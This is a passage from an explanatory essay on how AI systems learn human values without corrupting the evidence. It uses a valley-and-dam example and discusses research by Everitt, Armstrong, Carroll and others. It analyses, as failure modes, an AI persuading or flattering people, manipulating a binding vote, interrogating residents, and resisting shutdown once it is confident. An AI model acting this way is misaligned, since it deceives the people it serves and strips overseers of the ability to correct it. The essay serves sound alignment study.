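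In the valley example, suppose the original process counts flooding as right if most of the returned forms favour it. The default policy is to post every resident the engineers' report, the map and a form, and then do nothing. The AI considers two environments equally likely. In one, this policy would produce a majority for flooding with probability 0.2, and in the other with probability 0.9. So the AI's probability that flooding is right is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

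If the AI now persuades everyone, every form comes back with a yes, which the original process would treat as settling the matter. But persuasion would have worked equally well in both environments, so the forms don't help the AI tell which one it is in, and its probability stays at 0.55. If it reads some old letters instead and comes to think the friendlier environment 80 per cent likely, the probability rises to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76. The AI can still learn from evidence about its environment, but it can't move the probability towards a more convenient answer by persuading people.

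Everitt and colleagues draw this design as two copies of the world, an actual one and an imagined one in which the AI follows the default policy. The reward function comes from the imagined copy and is applied to what happens in the actual one. According to their Claim 5, the AI's only possible motive for influencing its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the imagined reward function. This claim needs the same three assumptions as Claim 2.

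On the grid, the default policy is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would lead to a reward for diamonds. It then fetches diamonds without visiting the user.

A counterfactual learner aims at the result of an imagined survey, which may differ from the fixed responses. Suppose the postal round stops at the bridge, so the forms would never reach the farmers. A direct learner that discovered this would give more weight to what it knows about the farmers. A counterfactual learner would keep aiming at what the people on the near side of the bridge would have written, even if it were certain that the fixed responses supported the opposite conclusion.

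In return, the designer avoids the difficult job of specifying a likelihood model, which a direct learner needs and can't learn from data. A counterfactual learner only has to predict how people would fill in a form, and it can learn to do this from ordinary experience with people and forms.

### Choosing the harmless policy

The default has to be a policy under which people would still say something useful. "Never switched on" may not meet this requirement, even though it sounds like the safest default. In that imagined world, the designers would discover that their machine hadn't started and might spend the hour looking for the fault, so the envelope could easily stay empty.

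The AI also has to leave people more or less as they are, which conflicts with collecting their answers. An AI that did nothing would influence nobody, but it would collect no answers. If it held long interviews, it would collect many answers, but some residents would change their minds along the way.

When people disagree, the default policy determines whose opinion counts. On the grid with the two parents, the counterfactual agent deferred to the mother only because the default policy went to her. It would have deferred to the father if the researchers had chosen a default policy that went to him. An AI that asks the whole valley avoids picking one person, but the designer still has to choose who receives a form and how to count the replies.

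If the default policy ran for forty years, the AI would aim at what the residents would say after forty years without its interference. Their values could drift a long way in that time for ordinary reasons. So if the aim is to recover the fixed responses, the imagined survey should take place soon after the first of January, but then it can't include plans that the AI invents later.

One could define a separate imagined survey for each plan by asking what the residents would have said on the second of January if someone had shown them that plan. But someone has to describe the plan to these imagined residents. If the AI writes the description, it can choose flattering words, and so choose among imagined surveys with different results. The designer would need a fixed rule for describing plans that nobody has thought of yet.

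### An answer that nobody can check

An AI can check the result of a real survey, but it can't observe what the result of an imagined one would have been. If it wrongly believes that the residents would have welcomed the reservoir, it will never receive survey responses that show the mistake.

Everitt and colleagues think the AI can estimate the imagined result if the causes that produce it are stable, can be learned, and work the same way in both worlds. For example, if people answer postal surveys in much the same way whether or not an AI manages their water, the AI can learn from surveys elsewhere. But the more it has changed the valley, the less the people it observes resemble the people it has to imagine. After thirty years of managing the water, its best evidence about the imagined people may date from before it started.

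Designers could partly test the AI's predictions by picking a few villages at random, having the AI predict the result of the default policy there, and then making it follow that policy. Good predictions would give them some confidence in the AI's method. However, the test would cover villages where the AI had so far done little, and its predictions are most likely to fail where it has done a lot.

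### Learning only from the past

The envelope from an hour ago is the simplest of the three. A designer can copy it by locking away the records people left before the AI's first action and letting the AI learn about rightness only from those records. The AI then doesn't need to know how people answer once it has persuaded them, because the archive contains no such answers. It also doesn't need to imagine a world without itself.

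To keep the evidence frozen, the designer has to do more than protect the files. The AI has to observe the present world to run the water supply, and it will see residents protesting outside the pumping station. An ordinary Bayesian learner would treat the protest as evidence about the residents' values. The designer must prevent the AI from drawing that inference, however obvious it is.

One drawback is that the AI runs out of data. If the archive leaves the AI 60 per cent confident in the dam in the next valley, as in the earlier example, it will build that dam for an expected score of 2, although asking one honest question would have raised the expected score to 4.

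The archive may also contain no evidence about how to judge a new option. Suppose one reward function rewards preserving a village's old houses and another rewards keeping its neighbours close together. Every plan people discussed would have kept both or destroyed both, so the two functions predict the same letters and votes. The AI now finds a way to move all the neighbours together to a new site and flood the houses. If it started with odds of 70 to 30 between the two functions, the odds are still 70 to 30 after it reads the whole archive. More documents of the same kind wouldn't help it decide between them, but talking to a resident might.

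In Christiano's 2012 proposal, a model of one human brain reflects for centuries and then supplies the AI's goal. He was formalizing what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", in which designers tell an AI how to find its goal instead of writing the goal out. The brain model is a frozen record, but the simulated person can still think about options that nobody had imagined when the designers made the model, so his final scoring can cover them.

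Until the AI could run the simulation, it would have to guess the result from other evidence, much as a direct learner does.

The simulated person might also let the AI influence his answer. Over several centuries he could build computers and use them to predict what powerful AIs would do, including the one waiting for his answer. His conclusions would then depend partly on how that AI behaves, which could give it a reason to behave in whatever way led him to give it an easier goal. To prevent this, the designer would have to make sure nothing in the simulated environment could run or predict such an AI.

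### Corrections that the AI ignores

Everitt and colleagues point out that a direct learner won't learn from a correction that it judges uninformative. This helps if the correction really is mistaken, but if the AI's likelihood model is wrong, it may also dismiss a good correction.

The model that kept the AI honest earlier has this flaw. In it, persuaded people say no 5 per cent of the time whether or not the fixed responses favour the dam, so the AI ignores a persuaded person's no as well as her yes. Suppose that persuaded people actually say no 1 per cent of the time if the fixed responses favour the dam, and 10 per cent of the time if they don't. Someone who still objects after hearing the AI's best arguments is then strong evidence against the dam. Her no should lower the AI's probability that the fixed responses favour the dam from 50 to about 9 per cent, but the AI leaves it at 50.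 If the AI has already talked to everyone in the valley, it learns nothing from any of their answers.

Another reason a counterfactual learner can ignore a correction is that nobody would have made it under the default policy. If the AI builds the dam and the wells run dry, the designers may realize that their form never asked about wells, add the question, and send the forms out again. In the imagined world, where the AI only posted the original forms, there was no dam and nobody noticed the omission. So the AI disregards the correction, which the designers made only because it built the dam, and keeps following the result of the original form.

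An AI with frozen records ignores every later correction, by design.

The designers must therefore settle a great deal before they switch the AI on, a drawback that Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. A direct learner needs a good likelihood model and a prior that gives the true reward function some probability. If that probability is zero, even honest answers from every resident won't lead the AI to the true function. A counterfactual learner needs a good default policy and a sound rule for interpreting the replies. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and to change later.

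### Letting people replace the learning process

Everitt and colleagues propose combining uninfluenceable learning with the indifference of a TI-ignoring agent. The combined agent is indifferent only to changes in its *learning process*. Armstrong had already used an "indifferent" agent in 2015 to keep an AI from steering its own values.

At each moment, the AI predicts what its current learning process will conclude from future evidence and scores its plans by those conclusions. It therefore still values information and prepares for several possible answers. But it plans as though the current process will stay in place, so it has no reason to stop people from replacing it. When the designers discover the missing question about wells, they can install a process that uses the new form, and the AI will follow that process from then on.

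If the learning goes badly wrong, the designers can install a process that always returns the reward function the AI holds at the time. The AI then becomes an ordinary TI-ignoring agent. This stops the learning but leaves the AI with the function it has already learned, so the designers would still have to correct that function by hand.

The whole arrangement is no longer uninfluenceable, because what the AI eventually learns depends on whether people replace the process, and the AI's behaviour can affect that. The design removes the AI's motive to interfere, but not its ability. It also brings back the drawback of indifference, this time towards the learning process itself. The AI has a reason to keep the residents' answers accurate, because its present process uses them, but no reason to protect that process from vandals or to tell the designers that the form has a question missing. It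 would not spend an afternoon filing a report about the wells if it could use the time for something else.

Both kinds of learning can also require a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to turn their designs into practical algorithms and test them in settings where tampering is possible.

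## How can the AI tell sound human judgements from spoiled ones?

A direct learner that knows how persuasion affects people has no reason to persuade them, because it discounts testimony it has corrupted. A judge likewise gives little weight to a confession that police beat out of a suspect.

However, this works only if the AI's likelihood model is accurate for every kind of influence the AI might use. A judge can learn about forced confessions from cases where other evidence later showed who committed the crime, but the AI has no comparable cases.

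### Nothing to check the answers against

The AI can't learn its likelihood model from data because, as Everitt and colleagues pointed out, it never observes the intended reward. But before switching the AI on, designers could run a study in which they ask people about a plan, flatter them, and ask again. This would measure how far flattery moves people from their earlier answers, but not how far it moves them from the truth unless those earlier answers were reliable.

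The usual substitute is a general assumption about human behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues suggested treating people as noisily rational, or "Boltzmann rational", which means that they usually choose what serves their goals and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the simplest version, if saying yes is worth *u* more to a resident than saying no, she says yes with probability

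1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ).

She says yes 80 per cent of the time if *u* is 1.39 and 20 per cent of the time if *u* is −1.39, the same probabilities as for undisturbed people in the earlier dam example. Suppose the AI then persuades her to say yes 95 per cent of the time. The formula has no term for persuasion, so it can fit her new behaviour only by raising *u* to 2.94. The AI would conclude that she wants the dam more than twice as much as an undisturbed supporter does. Everitt and colleagues point out that corrupted data need not follow the formula at all.

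Researchers have built better models of human error, in which people are uncertain or make particular kinds of mistakes. But *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several of these models assume the human's policy stays the same over time, which is false when the AI has changed how that person behaves.

### Two explanations for the same answers

Suppose the AI has sent every household in the valley a weekly newsletter for five years. It then surveys thousands of residents, and 80 per cent favour the reservoir. One explanation is that the fixed responses favour it and people's answers are still reliable. Another is that the fixed responses condemn it and the newsletters have swayed people. If both explanations predict 80 per cent, the survey gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

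The survey rules out the possibility that the fixed responses condemn the reservoir and people are reliable, because only about 20 per cent would then have said yes. Let *s* be the probability that the AI gave, before the survey, to the newsletters having swayed people. Suppose the AI started out undecided about the reservoir, and thought that swayed people would say yes 80 per cent of the time whatever the fixed responses were. Then its probability after the survey that the reservoir is right is 1 / (1 + *s*).

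| Prior probability that the newsletters swayed people | Probability after the survey that the reservoir is right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 56% |

Surveying another ten thousand people would barely change these figures. The AI's conclusion depends on an assumption about newsletters that the designer supplied.

A blog post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation can change how probable the angel theory is relative to general relativity. Physicists needn't care, since they would make the same predictions with either theory. But an AI that acts on people's preferences has to care, because it will flood the valley under one explanation and leave it alone under the other.

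A commenter on the post gives two examples. An AI might correctly infer that someone who drinks coffee every morning would rather not need it, so drinking it is a kind of mistake. By similar reasoning, it might infer that people who avoid heroin are making a mistake, because they would act as if they wanted it once they had tried it.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

The AI would face this difficulty even if it had influenced no one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer a person's reward function, which represents what she wants, when her degree of rationality is unknown. They describe her by this reward function and a *planner*, which includes all her skills and biases and turns what she wants into behaviour. They assume that the AI already knows her policy, meaning what she would do in every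 situation, so it only has to split that policy into a planner and a reward function.

They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof is very short, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour anyway. Consider a farmer who votes against the reservoir at every opportunity. All of these explanations fit:

- She wants to keep the valley, and she votes sensibly.
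- She doesn't want anything, and she votes no by reflex.
- She wants the valley under water, and she always does the opposite of what would serve her goals.

An AI that accepted the last explanation would flood the valley as a favour to her.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the silly ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to generate the farmer's policy, and the reflex explanation contains hardly anything else, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The explanation that she thwarts herself is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so those two are about equally long.

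The sensible explanation is probably longer than the reflex one because it has to describe her biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of such a person would have to say how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the case is less secure than the rest, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character.

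They conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Observation alone can't supply these. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

A response-dependent definition avoids part of the problem. Its target is how people would respond in conditions C, which is a fact about their policy. An AI that knew everyone's complete policy on the first of January could look up their responses without asking what they really wanted. But no AI has that knowledge, so it has to extrapolate from the few situations people have been in. Applying the definition also still requires assumptions about the planner. If conditions C require people to think clearly, someone has to decide which ways of thinking are clear. If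 the relevant response is approval, someone has to decide whether a particular yes expresses approval or reflex.

Examining how people reach their judgements might help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confident play, that *he* is ahead. Her action is the same either way. If Alice were a program, someone could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the variable labelled "cards" represents the cards, and the variables in a human brain aren't labelled.

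### What experiments can add

An AI could run experiments on people instead of only watching them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked when this would reveal a hidden bias. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown probability of success, and an observer sees only her choices. She learns from the results by Bayes's rule, but if she is biased, she misperceives some of them.

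Suppose she recognizes a success 90 per cent of the time and mistakes a failure for a success 30 per cent of the time. An option that succeeds half the time will seem to her to succeed with probability

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

She will behave exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of observation can distinguish the two users, and the classifiers they trained to do so did no better than chance.

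They get a better result for confirmation bias, in which the user discounts failures more heavily the surer she is of success. The observer makes her favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In the simulations, the two users' next choices were almost completely different after 16 forced failures. When the observer had to wait for the user to pick the option herself, the test took 27 rounds.

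Waiting for a biased user to learn better may not work. Biechy and colleagues prove that confirmation bias can keep her choosing an inferior option forever. After 1,000 choices, their biased users had lost 17 times as much as the unbiased ones.

Experiments therefore give the AI evidence it couldn't get by watching, but only about some biases. If the user's misperceptions don't depend on her beliefs, and she never mistakes a failure for a success, forced failures reveal nothing. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias.

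The experiment works because the observer caused the failures and so knows what a reliable user should have learned from them. The AI in the valley doesn't already know the answer to any moral question. It could test residents on facts, for instance by showing them a map on which the water covers the cemetery and later asking whether the cemetery would stay dry. If the flattered residents did badly, the AI might trust them less about the reservoir too, but it would be assuming that people who misremember a map also make poor moral judgements.

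Experiments can't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result either, because a complete policy already includes how the farmer would react to every experiment. Biechy and colleagues can separate their users by assuming that both users want successes and learn by Bayes's rule. Those assumptions are normative, and Biechy and colleagues say that their guarantees hold only relative to their assumed model.

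They also warn that identifying a bias doesn't correct it, and that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away. They would prohibit all fabricated outcomes. An AI that deceived the residents to test whether they were reliable would also be influencing them.

### Which influences improve the evidence?

Some influence is useful. Suppose the AI is again undecided about the dam in the next valley, which scores +10 if it is right and −10 if it is wrong. Before it asks a resident, it can show her an accurate map, flatter her, or leave her alone. These are invented probabilities for her answers:

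| What the AI does first | Chance of a yes if the dam is right | Chance of a yes if the dam is wrong | Expected score of asking, then deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Shows her the map | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Flatters her | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, a direct learner shows her the map and doesn't flatter her.

The designer can choose such numbers partly by using the definition of rightness. If conditions C require people to know the relevant facts, the map brings the resident closer to the conditions in which her fixed response counts, while flattery doesn't. So an influence should improve the evidence if it brings someone's circumstances closer to conditions C and leaves her dispositions as they were on the first of January.

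Many influences both inform her and change her in other ways. The AI might show her a film of the flooded cemetery set to mournful music, which contains facts but also creates a mood. Or it might talk to her every evening for six months, until she knows everything relevant about dams but has also become a rather different person.

Armstrong and Mindermann try to define illegitimate influence by its results. On their definition, an AI *overrides* someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves that reward function badly. A manipulative advertisement does this if it leads her to buy things that don't serve her goals, whereas an informative one needn't. But the AI can apply this definition only if it already knows her reward function, because her behaviour after the advertisement could also mean that she is still fully rational and now wants the product.

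Their definition also lacks a natural baseline, because it measures how badly someone does against the best outcome the AI could have arranged. An AI that leaves a muddled person as she is therefore counts as overriding her, because it could have made her more rational. They acknowledge that the definition doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination.

### When people's standards change

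If the AI can change what people want, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, whose wants should it serve? Carroll and colleagues study this with a dynamic-reward model. At each step, the world is in a state *s* and the person is in a "cognitive state" θ, which includes her beliefs, emotions and preferences. The AI's action *a* can change both. Each θ has its own reward function.

They call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by all the reward functions she could come to have. For example, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to forget that and order her some fast food. To tell the assistant what to maximize, a designer has to fill in the missing subscript in

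Σ R_?(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The eight notions of alignment that they compare fill it in differently, sometimes with a restriction on what the AI may do.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | The AI gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
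| Initial reward | The person as she is at the start | The AI may lock in her early views or make her permanently unhappy |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her views improve beyond that, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how she changes | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
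| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, looking one step ahead | Some manipulation pays immediately, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | The version of her that the designer considers correct | The designer may choose badly, and the AI may still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that could exist | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

Carroll and colleagues propose the last notion themselves. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name) if it scores at least as high as the AI doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. From these policies, the AI chooses one that no other beats under some of her reward functions without doing worse under others. This allows influence that every version of her would welcome. But Bob's two reward functions conflict so sharply that the AI may only do nothing.

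Having an AI plan less far ahead removes its incentive for slow manipulation but can also hide the drawbacks of quick manipulation, so it isn't a general remedy. For instance, clickbait wins attention now but loses trust later, so a recommender system that looks one step ahead will use it, while one that looks further ahead may not.

We may not be able to identify the right notion from the mathematics either. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe a case where the influence looks desirable. If the AI were offering Bob piano lessons that he dreads at first and later loves, many people would want it to persist.

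A rigidified definition fills in the missing subscript with one fixed standard at every step, so it is a form of privileged reward. It differs from initial reward because it uses how people would have responded in conditions C, not what they thought when the AI started. If the fixed responses favour letting adults change their minds about food, the AI should still order Alice's fast food.

However, Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows every reward function and how its actions would change them. A real AI would have to learn about the fixed standard from people in their present cognitive states, and it may already have changed those states.

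Some researchers also object to fixing the subscript at all. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) holds that people construct their preferences over time, partly through interacting with AI, and that alignment should therefore include measuring and governing AI's influence on those preferences.

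A defender of fixed responses can answer that a disposition may exist before anyone has formed an opinion, and that the fixed responses may favour giving people room to change. That answer is fair if people's responses in conditions C are reasonably stable. But if a resident would approve of the reservoir if she heard the engineer first and disapprove if she heard the vicar first, conditions C have to specify who she hears first. Governing the AI's influence wouldn't avoid the problem, because the governors would still have to decide which influences were acceptable.

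### Is the sorting circular?

Telling sound human judgements from spoiled ones seems to require the moral knowledge that the AI is looking for. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint in *Full-Stack Alignment* about attempts to clean up people's preferences. Economists may exclude choices that people make under addiction, for example, and others correct preferences for bias or missing information. But the preferences themselves don't settle which conditions to exclude or what counts as full information, so someone has to bring in those judgements from outside.

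In the valley, the AI has to know whose answers to trust before it can learn whether the reservoir is right, so it has to know which influences spoil people's judgement. But whether the mournful film spoils their judgement or improves it seems to depend on how much the cemetery matters, which is part of what the AI wanted to learn from them.

The best reply is that the AI can infer both things together. Suppose it shows one group of residents an accurate map and flatters another group. Most of the first group oppose the reservoir and most of the second favour it. The AI started out undecided about the reservoir. It gave a 5 per cent chance to the map misleading people and, independently, a 60 per cent chance to flattery misleading them. Assume that a misled group gives the wrong majority answer. Then exactly one group is wrong, and these possibilities remain:

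- The reservoir is right, the map misled people and the flattery didn't. This has a weight of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.
- The reservoir is wrong, the flattery misled people and the map didn't. This has a weight of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57.

The AI should now be about 97 per cent confident that the reservoir is wrong. Its confidence that the flattery misled people should rise from 60 to about 97 per cent. It learned both things from the same answers. Its starting assumptions were about maps and flattery in general, so it didn't need to know beforehand whether the reservoir was right.

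Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that they often agree, even though behaviour alone can't settle these questions for people or machines. So people must share some normative assumptions, which a designer could try to give to the AI.

Edelman and colleagues describe assumptions of this kind about changes in values. A change might count as an improvement if, from the person's own perspective, it corrects an error or omission in the old value. It might also count if it reconciles two conflicting values, as when someone torn between honesty and tact comes to see both as forms of respect for the listener. A resident who changed her mind about the valley after learning that it floods every winter could explain what she had overlooked, while a drugged resident could say only that she no longer minds.

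This answers the charge that the procedure is circular, but the AI still depends on assumptions it can't check. If the chance that the map misleads people should have been 50 per cent instead of 5, the same answers would make the AI only 60 per cent confident that the reservoir is wrong. It would need further assumptions to find out which figure was right.

People also have less in common than the reply requires. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the experimenters argued with them. Even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values.

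The designer could apply rigidification again, and count an influence as legitimate if people as they were on 1 January would have accepted it in conditions C. This would stop the AI from making manipulation legitimate by changing people's views about manipulation. But the AI would have to learn this second standard from the same people, and would risk spoiling their answers in the same way. Old court cases about fraud and undue influence might help, though they have the limits of any frozen record.

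Joint inference also needs people whom the AI has influenced in different ways, or not at all. If the AI had flattered the whole valley, it would have had no second group to compare with the first. Asking people to explain their changes of mind works better against drugs than against skilled persuasion. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI, it becomes hard to tell what a person would have said unprompted from what she merely accepted. An AI could give each resident a convincing account of what was wrong with her old view, and she could then explain her change of mind as well as someone who had really found a mistake.

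## Would an AI that wants only the truth about rightness leave people's judgement alone?

Suppose the designers have solved the problems described so far. The AI's learning process is uninfluenceable, so nothing it does can change which reward function the facts support. Its likelihood model is correct, so it knows how strongly to weigh an answer as evidence, whether the person giving it is honest, flattered or frightened. This AI never fools itself about what is right, but it could still have several reasons to interfere with people.

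### Getting better answers

A direct learner may want to make human input more informative, and Everitt and colleagues warn that even this can cause harm. Their example is an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about the user's preferences. They add that uninfluenceable learning doesn't stop an agent from speeding up its learning by undesirable means.

In the dam example, the AI began with even odds, and a resident's honest answer, correct 80 per cent of the time, was worth 3. An answer correct 99 per cent of the time would be worth 4.9. So the AI gains 1.9 from any method that makes her answers that reliable, such as questioning her through the night and checking each reply against her private letters. It will use such a method unless its reward function counts her distress and lost privacy as a loss of more than 1.9. If the same fact about the fixed responses settles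 the question for fifty similar dams, a single interrogation gains the AI 95.

A correct likelihood model gives some protection, because the AI discounts answers that fear has distorted. But this only steers the AI towards methods that produce reliable evidence, and close surveillance may produce very reliable evidence.

The AI may also want to protect its evidence from everyone else. A sermon, a divorce or a new job can make a resident a worse guide to her own fixed responses. An AI that cared only about evidence would therefore have a reason to keep a few villages cut off from outside influence, as a laboratory keeps a reference sample. This would leave the villagers' judgement alone in one sense, but they would probably resent being isolated.

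### What the evidence is worth

In the persuasion example, the AI had a reason to ask honestly because doing so was worth 3 and persuading first was worth 0. But the AI will give up at most 3 in other rewards to keep the evidence sound. If persuaded residents would also sell their land cheaply, and the AI's reward function values the savings at 4, persuading first is worth 4 and the AI persuades them. Its calculation already includes the loss of good evidence, which it values less than the savings.

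The order of events also matters. If the AI first asks the resident honestly, it gets evidence worth 3 points, and it can then persuade her and collect the savings as well, for a total of 7. Once it has her answer, even a saving worth 0.1 is enough to make persuading her worthwhile. So a direct learner has a reason to keep someone's judgement sound only while it expects to consult her again.

How long that is depends on how much it still has to learn. The value of a piece of evidence is the expected score of deciding with it, minus the expected score of deciding without it. With the same dam and the same 80 per cent reliable residents, it falls as follows:

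| AI's probability that the dam is right | Value of one more honest answer | Value of learning the truth for certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.1 |

At a probability of 0.8, one more answer is worth nothing, because even a no would only bring the AI back to even odds, where building and refraining have the same expected score. Two more answers together are worth 0.96, because two noes would make it refrain. No evidence is worth more than the figure in the last column. So if this dam were the only thing the AI needed to ask people about, once it was 99 per cent sure it would spoil the judgement of everyone in the valley for a side benefit of 0.11.

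### When there is nothing left to learn

The same decline affects whether the AI lets people stop or correct it. Some researchers hoped that an AI uncertain about its goal would defer to people, since they know something about the goal that it doesn't. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that covered AI alignment, explains why this deference may not last.

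The article imagines an AI with three equally likely ideas of its true goal. It starts to act on one of them and sees its programmers heading for the off switch. It concludes that this idea was wrong, which leaves two. In the valley, suppose the AI has begun to flood the land, the residents come to switch it off, and it now thinks the fixed responses favour either a dam elsewhere or a pipeline from the coast, with equal probability. If it builds the right one, it scores 10, and if it builds the wrong one, it scores 0, so guessing is worth 5. It thinks that the residents, left to themselves, would choose correctly but build less well, for a score of 7. The general condition for deferring is

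expected score of the AI's own best plan < expected score of what people would do without it,

and since 5 is less than 7, the AI lets them switch it off.

But the AI can also avoid the off switch, find out which project the fixed responses favour, and build that one. If finding out reduces the payoff by 1, this plan is worth 9, and the AI no longer wants to be switched off. It can resist before it finishes learning, because it can already foresee that it will be able to learn later.

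One proposal discussed on Arbital is to make the AI believe that it can't learn what is right from people. That belief would undermine the AI's reason for deferring to them, because the AI defers only if it thinks that people's behaviour tracks what is right, and such behaviour is evidence about what is right. If no observation could settle the question, the AI would average over the remaining possibilities and pursue the average as a fixed goal.

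Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped develop assistance games. Russell replied that an AI with a broad prior would converge gradually, and meanwhile would act cautiously and ask permission. He noted that in an earlier model of an off switch, an AI does at least as well by announcing its plan and letting people veto it, unless it is already certain what they would decide. Continuing to observe is also a plan that people might veto, for instance if the AI is blocking a railway line while it observes. Russell thought the disaster in the argument required a prior that gave the true goal no chance. If the AI ended up with a goal only 0.1 per cent different from the true one, people would probably still do far better than on their own.

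Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring well before it is certain, once "information value has dropped below cost of information". He expected any learning rule that people currently know how to write to reach that point with its average goal far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

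If the AI has a correct likelihood model and a prior that includes the truth, Russell has the stronger argument about the dam, because the AI will usually be right when it stops deferring. But it will also have lost its evidential reason to leave people's judgement alone, whether or not it is right about the dam. The designers also can't easily check that the model and prior meet these conditions. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes what they would want instead, an AI that allows for the possibility that its whole formula for learning from people is wrong, and so lets them watch and correct it. An AI that extracts everything its formula can use from the programmers and then ignores them doesn't meet that description.

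### Opinions that decide what happens

So far the AI has persuaded people in order to make savings that had nothing to do with their moral views. But people also act on their moral views, for instance by voting against a dam they think is wrong. Everitt and colleagues' result about direct learners requires that human input affect the world only through the AI's own decisions, and actions like these votes break that assumption.

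Keeping the survey secret wouldn't restore it. The same opinion produces both a resident's private answer to the AI and her vote in the village hall. If the AI changes the opinion, it changes the vote, even if nobody else ever sees the survey. There is therefore a path that avoids the AI's later decisions altogether:

decision now → resident's opinion → resident's vote → later state → score by the intended function

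Suppose the valley holds a binding vote on the dam. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the vote as a single answer, with the chances of a yes taken from the earlier examples. When the AI leaves the voters alone, the chance of a yes is 0.8 if the dam is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. When the AI shows them an accurate map, the chances are 0.9 and 0.1. When it persuades them, say by flattery, the chance is 0.95 whether the dam is right or wrong.

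| AI's probability that the dam is right | Leave the voters alone | Show them the map | Persuade them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 0.99 | 7.9 | 8.9 | 9.3 |

An unsure AI wants a well-informed vote because the voters may stop it from making a mistake, but a confident AI sees the vote mainly as an obstacle. When it is 90 per cent confident that the dam is right, it sees an 18 per cent chance that uninfluenced voters will block a right dam and only an 8 per cent chance that they will block a wrong one, so it expects most vetoes to be errors. If its only alternative is to leave the voters alone, it persuades them once its confidence passes about 83 per cent. If it can show them the map instead, it doesn't persuade them until its confidence passes about 94 per cent. The option to inform people therefore reduces the AI's motive to manipulate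 them but doesn't remove it.

Unlike the naive learner, this AI doesn't become more confident when it wins the vote. It is like a campaigner who sincerely believes in her cause. Nobody objects when she gives people good arguments, but nothing in the table gives the AI a reason to prefer good arguments when flattery wins more votes.

The AI's figures imply that persuading at 0.99 leads to better results on average, and if those figures are correct, it isn't making a mistake. The harm comes when something in the AI is wrong without its knowing. The designers most need the voters to be able to say no in those cases, and an overconfident AI will have the strongest motive to stop them from doing so.

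### Hiding things from people for their own good

An AI can also interfere with what people know about the world, even if it shares their goals completely. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study assistance games in which neither the human nor the AI sees everything. They define an AI's action as interfering with observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the human more information. One signal contains more information than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state, as one can make a blurred photograph from a sharp one but not the reverse.

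They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the AI's policy can still form accurate probabilities. She is less certain than she might have been, but she isn't systematically wrong.

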